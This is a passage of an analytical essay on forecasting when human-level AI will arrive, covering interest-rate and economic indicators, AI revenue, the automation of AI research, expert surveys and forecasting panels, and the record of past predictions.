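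Experience with newer models can make a lower requirement more plausible, but Kokotajlo could not have established by measurement that one year was the right number. When a published date moves by half a year, readers therefore need to know whether AI progressed faster than expected or the forecaster changed the threshold. Even people who follow the same evidence closely disagree about what it implies. After METR's reports of November 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but, unlike the project, put the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

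### Whether anything will announce the threshold

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no indicator will tell people in advance that AGI is close. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought this was because people don't want to look foolish by panicking, and that a fire alarm gives everyone permission to leave at once.

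Yudkowsky also thought that experts wouldn't see human-level AI coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10% chance about three years before he produced one. These cases show that success can surprise experts even when it is close, but Yudkowsky chose them for that reason. Hilbert expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis too soon, and a list of cases like his would make experts look too optimistic.

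In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubted that even real fire alarms work mainly by sparing people embarrassment. She pointed out that people often respond to dangers without any alarm. As evidence builds up, some people speak out, which makes it easier for others to join them. People who wait for one decisive signal, or despair because there won't be one, overlook this gradual process.

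Events so far fit Grace's view of how people behave better than the opposing view. The Indian Express reports that after several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. They did so without agreeing that any threshold had been reached. But Nvidia's chief executive and the US president opposed the idea, so the incidents were far from a signal that everyone accepts.

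Yudkowsky's claim about measurement has held up better. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months, and people still disagree about what that means. Time horizons would give little warning even to someone who knew the right threshold. If the threshold is one year and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best system will be at half the threshold less than four months before a system reaches it. That last doubling need not look different from earlier ones.

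People can still agree in advance to act at a value they know is below the threshold. Sarma and colleagues propose reconsidering any plan that assumes a late arrival once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or once it automates more than half of AI research. This way, people don't need to know where the threshold is, but they still have to choose how to measure AI's progress. AI's time horizon would have to double once to reach two weeks if it is measured on METR's tasks, where it is now a work week, but about five times if it is measured on OpenAI's own research tasks, where it is 2.2 hours.

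## Economic and behavioural signals of progress

A company that pays for an AI system, or hands work over to it, is using it on real work instead of test tasks. Spending, investment and delegation therefore respond to what AI can do, although they don't test it directly. These signals avoid some weaknesses of benchmarks, since revenue doesn't stop at 100% and has no test questions to leak into training data. But people also buy AI because it is cheap or because their competitors have it. A forecaster needs a reason to connect each signal to human-level AI, and needs to know what else could change the signal.

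### Interest rates

Investors who lend money for 30 years have to consider what the world will be like by then. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to infer whether they expect transformative AI. Someone who expects AI to make them rich has little reason to save, and neither does someone who expects it to kill everyone. If enough people believed either, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. The standard formula is

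*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including for the risk of death, *g* is expected growth, and *σ* is how strongly people prefer to spend evenly over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues assumed that transformative AI would bring a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth, and that without it growth would stay at 1.8%.

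| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's 2022 forecast) | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

With no chance of transformative AI, the model used by Chow and colleagues gives a 30-year real interest rate of 2.8%. The actual American rate was lower, at 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the market was badly wrong.

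The argument assumes that expecting faster growth makes people save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If it brought new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save more now to afford them. Greater uncertainty could also make people save as a precaution. Federal Reserve officials also disagree about how AI will affect rates. Michael Barr expects AI to raise them by increasing productivity and the demand for capital, while Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, expects it to hold down costs and inflation, which implies lower rates.

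Another objection is that only a small elite might expect to get rich. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices, so their expectations would still move interest rates.

The assumption that investors have judged AI correctly is harder to defend. Chow and colleagues point out that anyone who knew investors were underestimating AI could bet on rising rates, and they estimate that over $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone. But a bet against 30-year bonds can lose money for years before it pays off, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone overnight would not expect to collect. Few bond traders have special knowledge of AI, and those who do may not control enough money to move the market.

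A later study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), tracked US government bond yields around 15 release dates of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. They should have risen if the releases had made transformative AI seem closer. In the paper's model, the fall means that investors lowered either their growth forecasts or the probability they gave to extinction or unlimited abundance, two outcomes that have the same effect on bond prices. However, windows of this length overlap and together cover well over half of the two years, so other news could explain some of the fall.

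Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used three-day windows around news to study the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, close to what Chow and colleagues' model predicts for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But over the windows around AI releases, Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing explained only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Investors may learn about AI gradually by using it, which a three-day window would miss.

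Even a rise in interest rates that AI did cause might be weak evidence about human-level AI. The Minneapolis Fed reports that the five largest investors in data centres may spend nearly $1 trillion a year by 2027, about a fifth of all private investment in the United States. Borrowing on that scale tends to push rates up whether or not anyone expects the data centres to produce human-level AI.

### Nordhaus's tests

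Economic statistics record what has already happened, so they depend less on investors' opinions but respond later. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) searched these statistics for signs that information technology was about to make growth accelerate without limit.

In his theory, the economy produces goods with labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Information capital improves quickly and the economy can always make more of it, while the number of workers hardly grows. Growth speeds up if information capital easily replaces workers, because it then takes over a growing share of production. Otherwise, the shortage of workers limits growth. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation from an earlier version of the article in which growth accelerates even though technology improves at a steady 10% a year.

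Nordhaus tested several trends that the theory predicts. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the article, summarises the results. Productivity and wage growth were slowing down, although the theory predicts that they should speed up. Capital was slowly shrinking relative to output when it should have been growing, and capital other than computers wasn't getting cheaper quickly. Two trends matched the theory. Capital's share of national income was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and information capital was becoming a larger part of all capital, but at those rates each would take about a century or more to become dominant. One participant in the discussion counts two passes out of seven tests. The earlier version of the article had six tests, and Overcoming Bias counts four of them as rejected.

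Extending a trend at its current rate is an odd way to predict when an acceleration will happen, because the trend should start slowly and then speed up. The tests would also miss human-level AI that existed in a laboratory but had not yet spread through the economy. They are better evidence that rapid automation is not already under way than that human-level AI will not arrive in the next decade.

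Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds others. It drops the ratio of capital to output, because an economy that ran on machines might eventually get more output from each unit of capital, which would make the ratio fall instead of rise. The ratings for July 2026 were:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
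| --- | --- |
| Strong | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | 10-year real interest rate; computing's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | growth in output; two measures of productivity growth; energy use; two measures of how much of the money spent on a product goes to capital along its supply chain |

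The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate the values each indicator might have had if nothing had changed. It counts a value above 95% of the simulations as strong evidence, and one above 80% to 95% of them as mild. If nothing had changed, twelve independent indicators would produce an average of 0.6 strong ratings and 1.8 mild ones, so the two strong and four mild ratings are more than expected by chance. But both strong ratings are for trends that were already rising before 2019, and the lab deliberately counts the continuation of such a trend as evidence. An earlier edition rated interest rates neutral. Both editions conclude that there is no decisive evidence.

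Whether AI has raised productivity is also disputed. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports Erik Brynjolfsson's view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies had begun to benefit from earlier AI investments. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds it more likely that the growth came from companies shedding workers they had kept on since the pandemic. The tracker run by Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab still rated productivity growth neutral in July.

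### Revenue and investment

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than anything in those statistics. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Revenue should rise as AI approaches human level, because a system that could do any job could compete for the money employers now spend on wages.

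A forecaster can't say what revenue human-level AI would bring in without knowing how far competition will push down prices. Suppose the world's wages come to $55 trillion a year, about half of its output. AI revenue has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If it keeps tripling from $100 billion, it will reach $55 trillion in 2032. But if AI did all the work those wages pay for at a tenth of the price, revenue would only have to reach $5.5 trillion, which would happen in 2030.

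The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* gives both a revenue figure and a level of capability for successive dates, so one can be used to estimate the other. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's actual figure was around $65 billion, according to Todd. If revenue triples each year, being 1.7 times higher puts it about six months ahead of the scenario. But Todd also reports the project's finding that events as a whole had moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which puts them two to five months behind it over the 17 months since its publication in April 2025. Someone who had used revenue alone to judge capability would therefore have overestimated progress by eight to eleven months.

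Revenue can rise without any improvement in AI when companies find new customers or use investors' money to sell below cost. Revenue can also understate the value of AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up chatbots. The estimated value to users was substantially higher than the companies' revenue.

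Investment reflects what companies expect to earn later. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned roughly double that for 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and infer that the firms are preparing for a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That would be a very large gain for one industry, but it falls far short of machines that can do every job. Companies can also overinvest when each fears being left behind.

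Measures of how people work have changed much more slowly. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI accounted for 4.1% of American work hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025, and that only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Todd agrees that AI hasn't yet had large effects on employment or GDP.

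Scale explains part of the gap. Even $100 billion in revenue is only about a thousandth of the world's output, so revenue could triple twice and still be less than 1%. Spending is also uneven, since a software company can pay for thousands of hours of AI work while most other firms use a chatbot to draft emails. Slow adoption is therefore compatible with very capable AI, but it counts against forecasts that define the milestone by deployment or economic effects.

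### How much AI research AI does

Automating AI research could bring human-level AI closer before AI has much effect on other industries. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research and development its model Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Reuters reported the August figure in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026).

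Anthropic grades the work by how far Claude has automated it, and counts Claude as leading when it does the work under human supervision. Anthropic's models assign the grades, and the company reports the results itself. Errors in grading who did the difficult part could distort the index, as could a change in the kinds of work Anthropic records. The rise is too large to dismiss as noise, but the exact percentage is hard to interpret.

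Other companies report similar trends. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They also report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures measure how much researchers use AI and how much code they produce with it, but not how much faster the research goes.

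METR tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

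The tools have improved a great deal since then. In METR's follow-up, *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. Many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the work on which AI helped most. Their reluctance to work without AI suggests that they found it useful. But the first trial showed that developers can find AI useful while it slows them down. How much we can learn from what people pay for or delegate to AI therefore depends on how well they judge its benefits.

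The same problem affects surveys. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a METR survey put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and that Anthropic's staff put theirs at roughly four times. In the first trial, developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their real gain would be about 2.7 times.

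### Why a large share can mean a small speed-up

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and AI can do 26 hours of that work ten times as fast. The project now takes 74 + 2.6 = 76.6 hours, so it goes only 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 74 hours would remain.

| Share of the original work done by AI | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
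| --- | --- | --- |
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The speed-up can be smaller still, because some of the work AI does may be work that people wouldn't otherwise have done. If a team does 74 tasks as before and AI does 26 extra ones, AI leads 26% of the tasks but the original 74 get done no faster.

Experiments are another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Even if AI writes the code for an experiment in a minute, the experiment still takes time to run on the available chips. AI could help by choosing better experiments, but that takes judgement, which is harder to automate than coding.

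### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep accelerating progress if companies stopped adding human researchers and chips. It could if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%, which they put at about 1, because both have been growing roughly threefold a year;
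- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index;
- the number of index points gained for each proportional unit of algorithmic improvement, which is about 6.5, so that algorithms that are 1% better add 0.065 points.

For each round of improvement to be at least as large as the one before, the second quantity must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been about 9% since coding agents came out, which makes the product 0.59. If researchers improve algorithms by 1%, the resulting AI helps them find another 0.59%, then 0.34%, and so on, until the gains die out at a total of about 2.4%.

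The 9% could easily be too high. With the index rising by about 15 points a year, it implies that research productivity grows 3.6-fold every year, which is hard to reconcile with METR's survey. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% and reverse the conclusion. But tenfold progress, combined with the growth in training compute, should have raised the index by about 25 points a year, so either that estimate or the figure of 6.5 must be too high. Lowering the 6.5 to match the observed rise would bring the threshold back up to about 12%.

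Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that AI's effect on research is growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The pace of progress might not reveal whether this has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. It concludes that this feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid without self-amplifying feedback, for example because companies keep buying more chips.

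The acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will become very good at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making algorithms more efficient, while other useful abilities improve more slowly. AI research could then speed up sharply while productivity and employment elsewhere hardly changed. A forecaster who relied on Nordhaus's tests would see nothing unusual, and one who relied on Anthropic's index might expect machines that can do every job to arrive much sooner than they will.

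## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and their record

Every method described so far requires someone to choose a number by judgement, such as a first-trial probability or the time horizon that would count as human level. Another approach is to ask many people for a date and combine their answers. The result depends on what those people believe and how the question is worded. It helps a forecaster only if their beliefs reflect how hard human-level AI is to build.

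### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. In 2023 it invited everyone it could reach who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. Its *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that 15% took part, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so few people could have based their decision to reply on how much AI worried them.

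A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who decline have different views. AI Impacts found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average researcher to reply. The preprint of the survey paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), reports that this group also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If they had replied at the average rate, the combined date would have been slightly earlier.

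Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that publishing AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting. AI Impacts recommends treating the survey's forecast dates as rough estimates.

### Two ways to ask for the same date

As explained earlier, half of the respondents named years for given probabilities of HLMI, and the other half named probabilities for given years. These should be two ways of describing the same curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers from 2023 before any processing:

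| Years after the survey | Chance of HLMI, from people asked to name years | Chance of HLMI, from people asked to name probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10% | |
| 10 | | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | |

AI Impacts randomly assigned some respondents to name years and others to name probabilities. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues found that the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040, and the second group within 34 years, by 2057. Because the assignment was random, the difference must come almost entirely from how the question was asked. The published date of 2047 weights the two formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

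Changes between surveys are easier to trust than the dates, because each survey uses the same question formats. In 2022 the two formats combined gave a wait of 37 years, longer than either format gave in 2023, so researchers did change their minds between the two surveys. ChatGPT came out in the same period.

### From answers to a curve

Each person supplies only three points, so Grace and colleagues fitted them with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters. Such a curve can pass through two points exactly but usually misses the third. In one case that Adamczewski found, a respondent estimated a 90% chance of the milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve had a value of 99.98%.

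The fitting procedure allows this because it minimises squared differences in probability, so moving an answer from 90% to almost 100% adds no more error than moving one from 45% to 55%. Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through all three points, but the combined result hardly changed, because errors for individual respondents mostly cancel out in a sample of this size.

How to combine the curves matters more. For each year, AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities. The alternative is the median, and three invented respondents show how the two differ:

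| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance by 2040 | 5% | 10% | 90% | 35% | 10% |
| Chance by 2080 | 20% | 90% | 100% | 70% | 90% |

Averaging forecasters' probabilities for each year gives a wider spread of dates than taking the median, because one enthusiast raises the mean in the early years and one sceptic lowers it in the later ones. Both methods also mix each forecaster's own uncertainty with disagreement between forecasters. A combined 50% can come from a group in which everyone says 50% or from one in which half say 0% and half say 100%.

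A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more influence to extreme answers. If one person says 10% and another lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric method's result falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method here because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a single respondent would determine the result.

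| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The mean probability of full automation of labor (FAOL) doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a minority of respondents gave it hardly any chance even centuries from now. Adamczewski's recalculated FAOL median is 2110, six years earlier than the published figure. His preferred version uses the median instead of the mean, but he has very little confidence that this is an improvement.

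His more useful suggestion is to show how much the researchers disagree, which the median year alone does not reveal. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the middle half of the answers ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

HLMI and FAOL describe nearly the same state of affairs, yet researchers have put them more than half a century apart in every survey. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* lists the first three pairs of dates, and the fourth comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site:

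| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the fourth survey only in September 2026, so the April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues gives 2047 as the latest figure. The fourth survey's newer date is also out of date, because it reflects what researchers thought before the advances of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. It believes that researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals it samples from.

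Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents who feared a war or a ban on research might have given later dates for FAOL. But they would have to think such disruption very likely for this to explain the gap. In the 2023 answers, the chance of happening by 2051 was more than 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL. If the two are the same event, disruption would have to prevent it in at least 60% of the futures in which it would otherwise have happened by then.

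The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They therefore had specific hard cases in mind. People who got the HLMI question had only the phrase "every task" to guide them, and may have pictured a typical task instead of the hardest one.

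For the last occupation, they most often chose computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, as Grace and colleagues report. AI researchers tended to name jobs like their own, perhaps because they know the difficulties of those jobs best. Programming has since turned out to be one of the things AI does best.

The preprint mentions two other possible explanations. People may think of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as done on a computer, or they may read FAOL as requiring companies to adopt the machines, although the question's wording rules this out. The gap remains unexplained, but AI Impacts could distinguish between these explanations by giving some respondents the FAOL question without the list of jobs, and others a version limited to work on a screen.

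Other answers are hard to reconcile too. In 2023 researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but only 24 to outperform people at every task. By December 2024 they expected HLMI in 2042 and, according to Todd, a solution to such a problem in about 2054. Both forecasts could be right, because human mathematicians haven't solved those problems either, but it would be strange if machines better and cheaper than every mathematician needed another 12 years.

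Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the expected dates of 32 specific tasks moved by an average of one year. Most researchers probably have no settled date and work one out when asked, so their answers depend on what the question brings to mind.

This weakens both dates. Researchers would probably give a later HLMI date if they took "every task" literally. The FAOL date may overstate the wait, because it is natural to assume that a job one can't imagine automating won't be automated for a century. Adamczewski found that HLMI gets far more publicity than FAOL, and his combined date of 2073 at least stops people from quoting only the date they like.

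### Platforms and panels

Forecasting platforms and standing panels ask people who practise forecasting, and ask them repeatedly. Their latest medians run from 2028 to 2050, a wide range but a narrower one than the 56 years between the survey's two dates:

| Forecasters | Target | Date of forecast | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus | weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | first general AI system, including the model car | July 2026 | October 2032 |
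| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI in non-physical work, if it arrives by 2100 | April to May 2026 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same | April to May 2026 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts | HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | FAOL | December 2024 | 2098 |

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of forecasting world events. The institute's panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, so an expert who gave both median answers would put the chance by 2050 at only 40%. That expert's overall chance would not reach 50% until sometime after 2050.

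Different definitions explain some of the gaps between the dates in the table. A system could pass all four Metaculus tests for weakly general AI and still be useless in most offices, so 2028 and 2050 don't contradict each other. But definitions can't explain why the institute's date is eight years later than the survey's date for HLMI. HLMI should come later, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the institute's definition leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost five times as much.

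Some of this could come from the institute's requirements that a company sell the system and that most panelists agree it qualifies. More of it probably comes from who answers and how much thought the question prompts. The institute defines a demanding standard using percentages and percentiles, much as the FAOL question lists specific jobs.

A looser definition has the opposite effect. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The percentages are rough because the sample is small. Under the stricter definition of HLMI, hardly anyone could say it already exists.

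Panel results can also be easy to misread. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the institute's panel, the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops cancer treatments, and a 28% chance of a slow one. A reader objected that the scenario results had been seriously misreported. Forecasts are especially easy to misread when a panel will settle the question by voting. Someone who expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario in 2030 is forecasting a vote share, and may be almost certain that the scenario won't come true.

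### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can score yet

People who forecast next year's events can earn rewards for accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 if they report 30%, but 0.25 if they report 10% or 50%. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

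Forecasters have much weaker incentives to answer a question about 2050 accurately. At an interest rate of 5%, a promise of $100 in 2050 is worth about $31 in 2026, and the platform may not exist by then. Forecasters would also get no feedback to help them improve. Researchers have tried three ways around these problems.

One is to score people on short-range questions whose answers bear on the long-range one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a "fast" world, in which human-level AI arrives by 2035. A certain test result within a year has an 80% chance in the fast world and a 30% chance otherwise. If the result comes in, the chance of the fast world rises to

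0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 53%

If a result is 80% likely whether or not human-level AI arrives by 2035, a forecaster learns nothing about that date from seeing it, however hard the result was to predict. A good short-range question must therefore divide people who expect human-level AI early from those who expect it late. Such questions are hard to find, because someone who expects human-level AI in 2060 can also expect rapid progress on a mathematics test next year.

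Conditional questions ask forecasters how likely an outcome would be if AI reached a given capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI progress would soon speed up so much that two years would bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, estimates rose to 18%. This figure is presumably for the superforecasters, since the experts' estimate was already 20%.

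These numbers have to fit together. If the superforecasters gave the month-long projects a 25% chance, then their overall 8% implies a chance of about 5% in the other scenarios:

0.25 × 18% + 0.75 × 4.7% = 8%

The advantage is that the forecasters have said beforehand what would change their minds. If AI does outperform researchers on such projects and they then move to 50% instead of 18%, their earlier answer didn't describe their views well. But nobody can score the 18% if AI never outperforms researchers on those projects.

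The third method, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say. Its designers reason that if members of both groups try to work out the truth, each person's best guess of the other group's forecast is their own best estimate. Ezra Karger and colleagues tested this in 2021 on questions whose answers later became known, and found that people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right. They also used it to estimate how many deaths different Covid-19 policies would prevent, which nobody can check.

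The test is encouraging for questions on which skilled forecasters share broadly the same evidence, which isn't the case for human-level AI. A forecaster who is convinced it will arrive in 2032, but knows the other group will probably say 2050, scores better by answering 2050. Reciprocal scoring would then give people with unusual knowledge a reason to hide it, and the panel would look more united than it is.

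### Early forecasts that came too soon

Forecasts of human-level AI from the first decades of the field have mostly failed. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines could do any human work within twenty years. In Michie's 1973 survey, computer scientists were roughly divided between those who expected human-level AI in 20 years, in 50 years and later. The first two groups, about two thirds of the respondents, were too optimistic if they meant anything like HLMI.

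For *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) read many of the old predictions in their original context and found the claim that AI researchers always promise human-level machines within twenty years exaggerated. The claim rests on a fairly small group of people in one period. Optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and after that few experts treated it as a medium-term possibility. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow purposes.

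In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, which MIRI had collected. More than a third put its arrival about 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If people in 1960, 1980 and 2000 all say "in twenty years", most of them can't be tracking real progress. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, but AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error.

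The collection is a biased sample of expert opinion. About 70% of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people who answered one interviewer in 2011 and 2012. People who expect AI soon are also more likely to enter the field and to publish a prediction.

Muehlhauser suspected a milder bias. Someone with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because less than ten seems too soon without a clear path and more than fifty seems overconfident. The median forecast had been moving back by about one year per year, which is consistent with this bias. The AI Impacts surveys have since broken the pattern. Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. However, 18 years falls in the range where Armstrong and Sotala found many failed predictions.

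In 2015, Muehlhauser confidently predicted that there would be no HLMI within ten years, and he was correct. His 70% interval for its arrival ran from about 10 to 120 years, which is so wide that it will be hard to prove wrong.

### Recent forecasts that came too late

Forecasts of specific abilities have a different record. The 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks, and counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. Researchers gave building a payment website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help each at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. By 2026, systems that could do a work week's worth of programming could almost certainly do both.

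That doesn't make the forecasts wrong, since an event with a 50% chance by 2028 may well happen in 2026. To test them, someone would have to judge all 39 tasks and check whether about half of those given a 50% chance by some year had become feasible by then. Comparing surveys with each other doesn't test the forecasts. In the newer surveys, researchers gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016. They now thought the earlier forecasts were too optimistic, even though they expected HLMI sooner than before.

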